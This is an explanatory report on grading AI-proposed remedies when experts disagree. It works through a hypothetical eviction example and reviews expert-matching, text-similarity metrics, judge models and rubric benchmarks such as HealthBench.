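# Evaluating AI-Proposed Remedies When Experts Disagree About What Would Work

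## What it means to grade a proposed remedy without an answer key

A remedy is an action proposed to fix or reduce a stated problem, such as a policy, a treatment plan, or a change to a failing programme. People now ask AI language models for remedies as well as for facts and computer code, and anyone who wants to know how good the models are at this has to grade the remedies they propose. For many other tasks, grading is easy. If a model gives 2 and 3 as the solutions of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, anyone can put the two numbers into the equation and see that it holds, whether or not they like the answer.

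Nobody can check a plan to cut evictions against an answer key. The nearest equivalent would be to carry out the plan and measure its effect, which is the difference between what happens with the plan and what would have happened without it. But a city that adopts the plan can observe only what happens with it. The city also usually tries only one remedy, so there are no results for the alternatives it rejected.

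Experts could stand in for the missing answer key if they agreed, but questions about what would work are often contested, meaning that competent, informed experts answer them differently. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, the planning theorists Rittel and Webber (1973) went further and held that policies responding to social problems "cannot be meaningfully correct or false". That seems partly right, since what counts as an improvement depends on what one wants. But once someone has fixed an outcome, a place and a period, whether one remedy would beat another on that outcome is a factual question, even though the grader doesn't know the answer when grading.

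Without an answer key, evaluators use a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for effectiveness. It can be a rating from specialists, a total from a rubric (a list of weighted criteria), or a grade from a judge model (a language model that grades another model's output). Any of these may track effectiveness well or badly, and evaluators can't tell which from a high score.

### The eviction example

In a hypothetical city, landlords file 4,000 eviction cases a year and 40% of them end in eviction, so 1,600 households lose their homes. The city's numbers and experts are also invented. Its officials ask a model how to reduce evictions. The model proposes either remedy A, emergency rent grants, or remedy B, free lawyers for tenants.

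Suppose the city adopts A and evictions fall by 200 the next year, to 1,400. If rising local wages alone would have reduced evictions to 1,450, the grants prevented only 50. B might have prevented 20 evictions that year, or 300, but the city will not find out because it didn't adopt B.

### Why experts split over A and B

If ten housing experts were asked to choose between the proposals, they might split five to five. Whether it makes sense to average their marks and call the proposals equal depends on why they split, and there are at least four reasons they might.

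The experts may predict different effects. One expects A to prevent 300 evictions a year and B 150, and another expects the reverse. Both want fewer evictions and have read the same studies, but they disagree about how many tenants lose their homes over a single missed month's rent, which a grant would cover, and how many have a legal defence that a lawyer could use. The evaluator should record their predictions as numbers, with probabilities, and keep them until a trial or the city's own experience gives some evidence of whose were closer. Until then, averaging the predictions is at least defensible, since both experts are estimating the same quantity.

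Suppose instead that only one of the two experts knows that the city's grant office takes eight weeks to pay and the court hears cases after four. Most people who learned this would mark A down. An average would blend an informed judgement with an uninformed one, and would probably be worse than the informed one alone. The evaluator can easily fix this by sharing the fact and asking both experts again before counting any judgements.

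More evidence won't settle a disagreement between experts who want different things. Suppose two experts agree that remedy A would prevent 250 evictions and remedy B 200, and that B would also win repairs for many tenants who were never going to lose their homes. One expert cares about how many households stay put and picks A. The other gives a lot of weight to tenants getting what the law owes them and picks B. Neither has made a mistake that an evaluator could correct. An averaged grade would include a trade-off that nobody chose, so it is better to grade the proposals separately on evictions and repairs and leave the trade-off to the people accountable for it, in this case an elected council.

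The remaining reason is that experts apply different grading standards, which has little to do with A or B. Two experts can both expect a plan to prevent 250 evictions, value that result equally, and still give the plan a 4 and a 2, because one grades it against the other proposals they review and the other takes off two points for any plan without a budget. The evaluator then has to spell out what a 4 means, have both experts grade several of the same proposals, and see whether the gap closes.

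These reasons are mixed together on real panels, and a vote alone doesn't separate them, but asking about each one can. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, asked specialists at 40 leading US research universities whether they favoured certain policies, how large they thought the relevant economic quantities were, and where they stood on matters such as redistribution. Sixty-five labour economists and 69 public-finance economists replied. Only one of the 13 policy proposals, a higher petrol tax, drew a strong consensus. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favour), the typical standard deviation was about 29, roughly what answers spread evenly over the whole scale would give.

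The economists' policy positions usually followed their values more closely than their estimates. Fuchs had already found something similar among 50 health economists, who agreed fairly well on what drives health and health spending but still disagreed about health policy. The result for the labour economists is tentative because only 39% of them answered, and several of the proposals (welfare payments, for instance) were themselves about redistribution, so a question about redistribution was already likely to help predict the answers. Even so, it suggests that a split panel may reflect different values as well as different forecasts. Fuchs and colleagues also asked for 95% confidence intervals. For most questions, a large share of those intervals missed the group's own average estimate, so giving more weight to the most confident experts looks unwise.

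Differences in standards are harder to identify, because experts can't always say what their standards are. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) worked with nine experts who had scored machine-written business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. They tried to make a small language model reproduce each expert's scores. When they edited the model using only facts about the expert's background, it matched the exact score between 20% and 39% of the time, depending on the expert. Adding the expert's own account of the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine, in one case by 13 percentage points, and raised it for only one.

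The method may explain some of that. The model had only 8 billion parameters, and the experts described their criteria after scoring, so the descriptions may be rationalisations. But if stated criteria are a poor guide to how an expert scores, sharing written criteria won't reliably get two graders to apply the same standard.

Imposing a single standard can make graders agree without settling what they disagreed about. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four language models sort 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops must stock if they accept food-assistance benefits. The models matched human labels on support or opposition more than nine times in ten, but came up with very different themes for the same comments. Deep disagreement between the models fell a lot when they were given a list of 17 categories drawn up by experts. Najera and colleagues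 argue that the list suppressed the disagreement without resolving it, since a comment that contains several arguments still contains them after every model has put it in the same category. The study had models sort comments rather than experts grade remedies, but the same risk applies. If the evaluator in the eviction example tells both experts to ignore budgets, their marks will converge, but the experts will still disagree about whether a plan without a budget is any good.

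### Three things a grade can measure

So far this report has used "grade" in one sense, but the word has at least three. A grader can assess the quality of the reasoning, which includes whether the proposal uses the evidence properly, gets its calculations right and explains how the action would lead to the result. A grader can also assess acceptability to experts, meaning whether competent specialists would endorse the proposal or choose it themselves. Or a grader can assess effectiveness, which is how large an effect the remedy has once someone carries it out.

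A proposal can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose the model writes a careful case for A, with costs, sources and a plan to pay the grants through the city's existing office. Eight of the ten experts endorse it, but none of them knows about the eight-week delay. The money arrives after most of the hearings, and A prevents 30 evictions out of 1,600. The proposal ranks high on reasoning and acceptability but very low on effectiveness. Suppose instead that the model writes a sloppy paragraph in favour of B, with an arithmetic error in the budget. The experts reject it because they doubt the city can find enough lawyers, but the city tries it anyway, finds them, and prevents 300 evictions. Experts might also reject a remedy that they expect to work. A year-long ban on evictions would bring the count close to zero, but many specialists would still oppose it because it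 might reduce the supply of rented homes.

Published evaluations tend to assess only the first two. Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, collected 493 recommendations from 110 official reports on care homes, foster care and serious incidents involving children. They gave GPT-4o, now an old model, the evidence behind such recommendations and had it write its own. Specialists with government policymaking experience then rated a sample on a three-point scale. Across the three sets of reports, the better of two prompting methods averaged 2.89 to 2.97 for coherence and 2.79 to 2.86 for relevance to the evidence. Agreement with the human-written recommendation was lower, at about 2.5.

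The raters also judged around 60% of the recommendations "actionable". An actionable recommendation is one that an agency could carry out, and the study measured nothing that bears on whether doing so would make a child or a care-home resident any better off. Edwards and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the rating to mean that the recommendations have practical, real-world utility.

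Measuring effectiveness is slow, and the results can be hard to interpret. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, describes a 2014 UK probation reform that had nothing to do with AI. The Ministry of Justice transferred low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies and tied part of the companies' pay to reoffending. It ran no pilot and went ahead despite objections from probation staff. Reoffending data take two years to arrive, and they showed that the share of offenders who reoffended had fallen slightly, while the number of reoffences per reoffender had risen by 22%. A grader who had chosen the first figure as the outcome would have marked the reform a modest success. Gilbert calls it a predictable failure, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million. Strictly, neither figure is an effect in the sense defined above, because both record change over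 time without showing what would have happened if the ministry had left probation alone.

### Why the question is practical

Governments already use tools that come close to this kind of grading. The UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* lists five pilots of AI tools in government teams in November 2025, including one of Parlex, which helps officials analyse parliamentary data. The Department for Business and Trade's *Transforming rapid evidence assessments with artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a prototype that finds research papers and recommends which ones deserve a closer look. These tools help officials read, while Policy Atlas, which gathers evidence on what other governments have tried, comes closer to ranking remedies. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports that 40 people at the Department of Health and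 Social Care and 10 at the Cabinet Office have used it in pilots on live policy questions since late 2025. Users valued it most for orienting themselves quickly and comparing what other places had done. One research officer at the health department said that it saved a great deal of time finding evidence, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before.

Weighing is the step that amounts to grading, and Nesta, the UK innovation foundation that builds the tool, has tried to automate some of it. Its *Using AI to generate policy blueprints* describes an early version in which a language model rated each intervention from one to five for strength of evidence and again for predicted impact. On the impact scale, a one stood for speculative claims and a five for strong causal evidence. As worded, this scale also measures evidence, so a remedy could score a five even if large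 trials had shown that it did almost nothing.

The makers also tried a judge model that rated documents out of five stars. According to Policy Atlas' *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool*, the ratings were inconsistent and users couldn't tell where they came from. In its replacement, a model sorts each document into a category of evidence, from systematic reviews at the top to expert opinion at the bottom, and fixed rules turn the category into a score. This score is easier to inspect and challenge, but it is still a proxy. Strong trials of free lawyers in other cities would put B near the top, but the invented city would still have to ask whether its courts and tenants resemble those in the trials.

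Officials have trouble showing the value of AI tools, let alone the remedies those tools propose. The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026), a review of a set of government AI projects, lists difficulty demonstrating value early on as a common barrier for teams.

Existing tests don't make up for the lack of an answer key. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues searched more than 1,300 papers for benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with scores) that a public body could use to choose an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Their six criteria were that the tasks be realistic, link up into a whole process and be specific to the public sector, and that the benchmark report performance, cost and fairness. Of 518 papers on agent benchmarks, 308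 had realistic tasks. Of those, 94 also tested a linked process. Only eight of the 94 concerned the public sector, and none of the eight reported all three measures.

A language model did most of the labelling, and Rystrøm and colleagues compared its labels with their own on a sample of 54 papers. They argue that the model was generally more generous than the human labellers, which would make the count of zero more reliable. But the model was stricter on public-sector relevance, the filter that cut 94 papers to eight. It marked 15% of papers as relevant, while the humans marked about 24%, so the filter may have removed a few eligible papers. The conclusion probably still holds, because only one of the 518 reported both cost and fairness. However, the six criteria do not include effectiveness, so a city that chose its agent using a benchmark that met all six would still not know whether the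 agent's proposed remedy would keep anyone housed.

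## Comparing a recommendation with what experts chose or wrote

The simplest substitute for an answer key is a record of what experts would do. An evaluator writes some scenarios, asks experts to choose or write a remedy for each, and treats their responses, called reference answers, as correct. The model then responds to the same scenarios, and its score is the share of its answers that match the reference answers.

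The experts have to answer without seeing the model's output. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review of medical studies, describes 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians picked a diagnosis from an AI system's list 84.2% of the time. The clinicians could see the list while they decided, so the review treats the figure as a measure of agreement, not accuracy.

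In the eviction example, suppose five housing experts choose between remedy A (rent grants) and remedy B (free lawyers), and three choose A. The evaluator records A as the reference answer. A model that proposes B then scores zero, although two experts chose B. It gets the same score as a model that proposes fining tenants who miss their hearing, which no expert supports. B would still score zero even if it went on to prevent 300 evictions and A only 50.

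The reference answer also depends on which five experts the city asked. If 60% of all housing experts preferred A, about 32% of randomly drawn panels of five would have a majority for B, and those panels would give the same proposal full marks.

A high match rate can also mean little if nearly every case gets the same answer. In *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure*, ChatGPT agreed with emergency physicians about starting beta-blockers, a common heart drug, in 90 of 100 cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected if both sides kept their usual rates of saying yes but ignored the patient. Kappa was −0.018, which puts c at about 90%, so a program that recommended the drug at ChatGPT's rate without reading the patient's file would have agreed with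 the physicians about as often.

### The homelessness benchmark

*What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied reference matching to policies on homelessness. Its benchmark has 170 scenarios, 40 each for Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend in Indiana, and Macau, plus ten that are not tied to a city. In each, a non-profit organisation has to choose among four policies. One Barcelona scenario offers four ways to spend 24 million euros of EU recovery money: 92 container homes, ordinary flats with permanent tenancies, rent vouchers with job coaching, and a community land trust. The researchers wrote a first scenario by hand with experts, and GPT-4.1 wrote the others on that pattern.

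One expert each from Barcelona, Johannesburg and South Bend ranked the four policies in ten local scenarios and in the ten general ones. Le Coz and colleagues told the experts there was no single correct answer, but used their rankings as a "gold-standard baseline" for the models. They mainly compared the experts' rankings with GPT-4.1's. Rank correlation here is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones.

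| Pair compared | Scenarios | Same top choice | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Johannesburg expert | Local | 50% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 and South Bend expert | Local | 60% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 and Johannesburg expert | General | 20% | 0.13 |
| GPT-4.1 and South Bend expert | General | 60% | 0.33 |
| Johannesburg and South Bend experts | General | 40% | 0.07 |

Picking at random would score 25%. The two experts agreed on four of the ten general scenarios, so a model that copied the Johannesburg expert perfectly would score 40% against the South Bend expert.

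GPT-4.1 matched the South Bend expert in six of ten scenarios, while the other expert did so in four. Le Coz and colleagues find this notable, but six out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. GPT-4.1 had also written most of the options it was choosing among.

The mismatches are more informative than the totals. In a Johannesburg scenario about an open-air drug scene, the expert's first choice was a surge in policing. GPT-4.1 ranked that last and chose a supervised consumption site, on the grounds that it would save the most lives. Across the scenarios, GPT-4.1 more often chose policies that protect life and health, and the experts more often chose ones that build skills or social ties. These look at least partly like differences in values, but a match score counts each one as a model error. With one expert per city, we also can't tell a local consensus from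 one person's preference.

### What the simulation can establish

A match score doesn't measure whether the expert or the model made the better choice, so Le Coz and colleagues also tried to compare the effects of their choices. They took three Barcelona scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and the expert had picked different policies, and ran both policies through an agent-based simulation, in which 80 simulated people, or agents, follow simple rules. Each agent has 14 needs, such as food, sleep and friendship, and each need has a satisfaction level between 0 and 1 that falls every hour. Every hour, the agent takes whichever of 11 actions best serves its needs, according to a table of how much each action satisfies each need. A run covers about two months.

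The researchers simulated a policy by having DeepSeek-R1, another language model, read it, predict which needs it would improve, and change a few numbers in that table, usually by 0.01 to 0.03. They then compared ten runs using the changed table with ten using the original.

In the scenario about the EU money, GPT-4.1's choice raised average satisfaction by 0.02 to 0.04 in all four groups of needs. The expert's choice raised safety and self-esteem by about 0.03 but lowered belonging by 0.036. In another scenario, the two policies differed by no more than 0.003 on every measure. In the remaining scenario, the expert's choice again did worse on belonging. Le Coz and colleagues conclude that the model's policies could be better at meeting homeless people's needs overall.

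That conclusion is too strong. A simulation like this can show consequences of its assumptions that are hard to work out in one's head. For example, it might show that a policy that draws people to one place leaves them less time for friends. But it can't show that the assumptions are true, and the central one here, how much each policy helps, was DeepSeek-R1's guess. The instructions also required the model to change the table, so it couldn't conclude that a policy would do nothing.

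The table is also a poor fit for the question. A homeless agent can beg, sleep on the street or go to a reception centre, but the table has no action for moving into a home, so it probably cannot distinguish container homes from permanent flats. Some of the differences have p-values of 0.001, but this only means they are unlikely to come from the program's random draws. The simulation would be better evidence of real effects if it reproduced the measured results of policies that Barcelona has already tried.

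### Matching a panel of economists

A larger panel reduces the influence of one expert's taste, but evaluators still have to combine many answers into one reference answer. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) used the Clark Center's panels of prominent academic economists, who rate their agreement with statements about economic policy on a five-point scale. They collected 45,983 responses from 179 economists to 885 propositions published between 2011 and 2026, and put the same propositions to 15 models. For each proposition, the reference answer was the option the economists chose most often.

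The share of answers that exactly matched the reference ranged from 45.2% for Grok 4.1 to 64.6% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. The economists' answers matched it 52.4% of the time, even though each economist's vote had helped to decide it. So 13 of the 15 models matched the reference more often than the average economist did. This doesn't show that they are better at economics, because a model that had learned only the profession's majority view would also do well.

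Gürdal and Torul scored the models against the economists' most common answer, whether 40% or 90% of the economists had chosen it. They acknowledge that this treats agreement with the most popular view as correctness. The models' average error was about 0.43 points higher when the standard deviation of the economists' votes, a measure of their disagreement, was one point higher. The models also did somewhat worse on recent propositions, but about three-quarters of that trend disappeared once Gürdal and Torul accounted for the economists' disagreement and uncertainty.

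The match rate can't support the conclusion that models fail on contested questions, though it may still be true, because the reference answer is weaker on those questions. Pairs of economists gave the same answer 46.5% of the time on the third of propositions with the least disagreement, and 31.2% of the time on the third with the most. Anyone's match rate would probably be lower on the most contested third, including that of a model whose economics was equally good on both.

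The models also almost never answered "strongly agree" (0.1% of the time, compared with 13.1% for economists), though they answered "strongly disagree" about as often as economists did (2.7% and 3.1%). The shortage of "strongly agree" answers lowers the exact-match score, because "agree" counts as a miss when most economists strongly agree. Counting neighbouring answers as matches raises the range to between 78% and 97%, but it also makes "uncertain" a match for "agree".

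Gürdal and Torul suspect that training for neutrality suppresses strong answers, and they tried to recover the models' underlying answers from their written explanations. They measured how close each explanation was to sample justifications for the five options. This gave "strongly agree" 22.3% of the weight, but exact matches with the economists fell to between 28% and 38%, so it is doubtful that the procedure recovered those underlying answers.

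### When the reference answer is a text

Comparing written remedies is harder, because two texts can recommend the same thing in different words. The standard automatic metrics count shared words. ROUGE-L, for instance, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, and scales its length to between 0 and 1. If the reference answer is "Offer emergency grants to tenants in arrears", then "Offer free lawyers to tenants in arrears" shares five of its seven words in order and scores 0.71, although it is a different remedy. "Help households pay overdue rent with one-off payments" is nearly the same remedy as the reference but scores 0.

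Edwards and colleagues ran into this problem with the recommendations on care homes and child protection discussed earlier. The models' average scores against the human-written recommendations were 0.004 to 0.028 out of 1 on BLEU, which counts short runs of shared words, and 0.11 to 0.25 on ROUGE-L. They were 0.45 to 0.59 on BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words' meanings.

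Metrics based on meaning can fail in other ways. Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025), in *Sci2Pol*, compared machine-written policy briefs with 85 that scientists had written about their own papers. BERTScore stayed high even when a brief lacked key sections, because the remaining words still overlapped. ROUGE, meanwhile, fell sharply after minor rewording. Wu and colleagues switched to having a model judge the briefs against written criteria.

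Edwards and colleagues tried using models as judges, but this did not solve the problem. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+ rated how well each generated recommendation agreed with the human-written one, on a scale from 1 to 3. The average ratings ran from about 1.7 to 2.6, depending on the judge and the set of reports. GPT-4o and Command R+ both gave higher scores to their own output. No automatic score correlated above 0.5 with the specialists' ratings of the same thing, and ROUGE-L and BERTScore generally tracked those ratings more closely than the Llama and Cohere judges did.

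Specialists gave the models' recommendations lower marks for agreement with the human-written text than for relevance to the evidence. Edwards and colleagues take this as a sign that models can offer a different and useful perspective. The gap may also arise because the evidence sometimes doesn't point to the human-written recommendation. In one of their published examples, the evidence is that one action plan's impact was impossible to evaluate and another plan was an unfinished draft, but the human-written recommendation is to make sure that care-home residents get annual reviews. No model could have guessed that from the evidence, and one that sensibly recommended finishing the draft would not have matched it.

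A model's score also depends on whose texts the evaluator collects. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) compared models' feedback on proposed US federal regulations with comments that people and organisations had submitted, across 558 rulemaking files. Where GPT-5-mini and a commenter addressed the same point, they took the same side 65% of the time if the commenter was a government body and 48% if it was a labour union. An evaluator who used government comments as reference answers would therefore give the same model a higher score than one who used union comments. Human commenters agreed with one another 75% of the time, more than any model agreed with them. The paper presents the benchmark as descriptive and doesn't claim that the comments are right.

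### Separating settled questions from contested ones

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sorted policies by expert agreement before scoring. Experts had a stable consensus for one side on five policies, including school vaccination and fluoride in drinking water. Ten others, including the minimum wage and immigration, were contested. When the researchers asked four models for their own opinions, all four gave answers that matched the expert consensus on all five consensus policies.

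The models then voted on behalf of 100 invented Americans, either by predicting how each person would vote or by estimating what would serve that person's interests. When the models gave more weight to long-term interests, average support for limiting carbon emissions, which experts favor, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On the contested policies, the same change moved the votes towards the models' own opinions. GPT-4o's votes agreed with its opinion 63% of the time when it predicted votes and 83% when it weighed long-term interests.

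Fulay and colleagues treat the first shift as a possible benefit and the second as bias. But the models' opinions matched the expert consensus on all five settled policies, so movement towards the models' opinions may explain both shifts. Sorting the policies into settled and contested was still a good idea. If the researchers had used a narrow expert majority as the reference answer on the contested policies, the same drift would have counted as skill or error depending on which side the majority was on.

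When there is no consensus, evaluators can also skip reference answers and report what models tend to choose. CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* does this with 400 scenarios. When the choice was whether to escalate a crisis, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17% of the time and a small Llama model about 45%. A foreign ministry would want to know these rates before using either model, but they don't show which model gives better advice.

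### When matching is defensible

Matching works best when nearly all experts would give the same answer. In *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy*, ChatGPT-4's advice on radiotherapy matched the decision of a hospital's tumour board in 76% of 101 cases. An independent specialist matched the board in about 90%. Because a second expert agreed with the board so often, the model's lower figure is a reason for concern, whereas a mismatch with one of the homelessness experts is not. But every patient got the treatment the board chose, so the study can't show how patients would have done on ChatGPT-4's advice.

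A small panel is also less likely to misrepresent the majority view when experts strongly agree. If 95% of housing experts preferred A, fewer than one in 800 random panels of five would have a majority for B. The experts might still all be wrong, since their agreement doesn't show how well they forecast the effects of remedies.

Matching can also help to screen for gross errors. Experts who split over A and B may well agree that fining tenants who miss a hearing is a bad idea. The evaluator can flag any proposal that all five would reject and have someone look at it, without ranking the rest. (Scoring against the whole spread of expert answers, and not only the most common one, is another way to avoid punishing B.)

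Matching still cannot credit a proposal for being better than the experts' own. A model gets the top score by reproducing the reference answers, and any departure from them lowers the score, whether it is an improvement or a mistake. In the study by Spangher and colleagues, between 55% and 63% of the models' claims were on a topic that some commenter had raised but made a point that no commenter had made. Some of those points may have been valuable and others useless, but none of them counted as a match.

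Using experts' answers as the key could penalize many correct answers where models are more accurate than the experts. *EconCausal* (2025), a benchmark of economic reasoning with its own answer key, includes a small comparison with three economists, who each answered ten questions per task. On one task the economists got 23.3% right, while commercial models averaged 50.3% on the same questions. If an evaluator had used the economists' answers as the key, the models would have been marked wrong on at least half of the questions they got right. Thirty answers are too few to settle who is better, and the economists did relatively better on some other tasks.

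## Building and scoring a rubric for a contested remedy

Evaluators can use a rubric to check a proposal for properties that very different remedies may share, such as a clear account of who would benefit, instead of matching it to the experts' choice. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define the usual score as a weighted sum of the marks on each criterion. Developers also use this score to train models. Someone has to choose the criteria and weights, and on a contested question those choices can determine which proposal scores highest.

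### How HealthBench grades a response

The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, and 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries wrote its rubrics. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation.

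For each conversation, physicians list what a good response should include or avoid and assign each item positive or negative points. *HealthBench*, Inspect Evals' documentation for a public reimplementation, gives the example of a woman with type 2 diabetes who is afraid of needles. A response earns 7 points for explaining how to monitor her safety and 6 for addressing her fear, and loses 8 if it fabricates clinical information. Most criteria apply to one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across conversations and cover behaviour on which physicians strongly agreed.

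A judge model then grades the response one criterion at a time. In each call, it receives the conversation, the response and a single criterion, and returns "met" or "not met", so grading one response can take 10 to 20 calls. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge and compared it with 60,896 grades that physicians had given to 29,511 responses. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies "met" and "not met" and equals 1 for perfect agreement. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI search summaries, repeated the check on 3,000 of the responses and got 0.707.

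This check covered only the 34 consensus criteria. In the Google study, 85% of the HealthBench criteria applied to a single conversation, so the check leaves open how accurately the judge marks most of a typical rubric. (Physicians also disagree with one another about some grades, the subject of *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026).)

The choice of judge can change the scores. Inspect Evals used GPT-4o mini as a cheaper judge, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.505 on 250 conversations, compared with 0.60 in OpenAI's paper. The score for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, rose from 0.16 to 0.22. The drop for o3 is too large to be sampling error, and the judge is probably the main reason.

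A low score doesn't always mean bad advice, either, because a short, correct answer earns few points when the rubric lists eleven things to mention. On HealthBench, physicians who wrote responses without AI scored 0.13, while the best models of April 2025 scored about 0.49. Completeness accounts for 39% of the benchmark's criteria, and physicians tend to be brief, so the scores don't show that their advice was a quarter as good. In *WHBench* (2026), a women's health benchmark, experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically wrote 200 to 500.

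### Scoring the two eviction proposals

Suppose a housing expert writes four criteria for the eviction example and weights them as in the table. A second expert accepts the criteria but chooses different weights.

| Criterion | First expert's weight | Second expert's weight | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the target group | +5 | +4 | Met | Met |
| States the expected effect with a range | +4 | +2 | Not met | Met |
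| Says what would show failure | +3 | +6 | Met | Not met |
| Claims certainty where experts split | −6 | −2 | Met | Not met |

HealthBench's formula is:

score = points for all criteria met, including negative points ÷ total of the positive points

With the first expert's weights, the positive points add up to 5 + 4 + 3 = 12. Proposal A earns 5 + 3 − 6 = 2 and scores 2/12, or 0.17. Proposal B earns 5 + 4 = 9 and scores 9/12, or 0.75.

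The second expert thinks a city learns most from a plan that specifies when to give up. This expert also distrusts predicted ranges and considers overconfident wording a minor fault. With these weights, A scores (4 + 6 − 2)/12 = 0.67 and B scores (4 + 2)/12 = 0.50, so A wins although neither proposal has changed. Both proposals name the target group, so that weight cancels out. A wins whenever the weight for stating what would show failure is larger than the weight for the range plus the penalty for certainty. That comparison is 3 to 10 for the first expert and 6 to 4 for the second.

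The four criteria grade how well the model has written up its remedy, not whether grants prevent more evictions than lawyers do. If the model added a range to proposal A and dropped the claim of certainty, A would score 12/12, but the grants would be no more effective.

*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026), which tests models' advice on digital privacy, safety and security, counts negative criteria differently from HealthBench. A response earns a negative criterion's points by avoiding the fault it describes, and those points count toward the maximum score. With the first expert's weights, the maximum becomes 18, A scores 8/18 (0.44) and B scores 15/18 (0.83). An empty response scores 6/18 (0.33), whereas HealthBench's formula gives it zero.

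For any single problem, the two formulas rank proposals in the same order, because HelpBench's formula only adds the same number of points to each proposal and divides by a larger total. Across many problems, they can rank models differently because the number of added points varies between rubrics. HelpBench's average of 82% across 18 models therefore can't be compared with a HealthBench score.

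In both formulas, a strength can make up for an unrelated fault. A proposal that met all four of the first expert's criteria would score 0.50 on HealthBench's formula despite its unjustified certainty. WHBench limits this by deducting 5 points for a safety failure and only 1 for poor formatting. ClinConsensus gives no credit to a response that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. But with a minimum like that, a proposal that just misses it gets the same zero as one that meets no criteria.

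### Reviewing the criteria

OpenAI put its next medical rubrics through more review. *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, and three or more physicians wrote and repeatedly adjudicated each rubric over three phases. OpenAI chose 525 examples from 15,079 candidates, making those that its recent models did badly on about 3.5 times as common as they were among the candidates. In about a third of the examples, physicians were trying to make the model fail. The best system, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, outscored physicians who answered in their own specialties with unlimited time and web access. Because of how OpenAI chose the examples, the scores don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, and the benchmark may be harder for OpenAI's models than for its competitors'.

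The new rubrics are also much shorter, averaging 2.16 criteria, compared with 11.45 in a sample of HealthBench. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the rubrics on both benchmarks would catch serious mistakes. The researchers took answers written by o3, had another model insert one clinical error into each, such as a wrong dose, and graded both versions. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the pairs and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

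The original answer and the one containing an error most often tied. Counting ties as half, HealthBench's rubrics preferred the original about 60% of the time, and HealthBench Professional's did little better than chance. So careful adjudication doesn't make up for missing criteria. Rubrics worked best when a criterion named the specific fact the error changed. Physicians can foresee that a model might tell someone with chest pain to wait, but they can't list every possible wrong dose.

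The eviction rubric has the same weakness. The people who wrote it didn't know about the grant office's eight-week delay, so they included no criterion for payment times, and A loses no points for the delay.

Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim in an answer against search results. In 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties, this method flagged about 78% of the inserted errors. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the unaltered answers, and nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong.

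### Writing criteria when experts disagree

HealthBench Professional has few criteria on openly contested points. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, used a language model to compare the benchmark's 1,135 criteria with clinical guidelines. Of the 985 clinical criteria, 881 had support in a guideline, and only nine concerned points where the guideline noted a lack of evidence or consensus. A rubric for cutting evictions would have much less settled knowledge to draw on, and the people writing it would have to decide how to handle the unsettled points.

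They could grade the reasoning but not the conclusion. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) instructs the model that drafts its rubrics to do this whenever a claim is debatable. For example, the criterion "recommends rent grants" might become "identifies a cause of eviction and gives evidence that it is common in this city". A and B could then both get full marks. But the rubric could no longer distinguish well-argued remedies that work from those that don't, which is the difference the city cares about most.

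Rubric writers could also give credit for any remedy on a list of acceptable ones. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, uses rubrics because several responses to the same patient may be appropriate. A model drafts each rubric from the consultation and the original physician's reply, with criteria weighted from −20 to +20. Physicians then send back corrections until they have no more. Since the draft starts from one physician's reply, an alternative may get credit only if a reviewer thinks of it. For evictions, the list might include grants, lawyers and mediation, but it wouldn't help the city choose among them.

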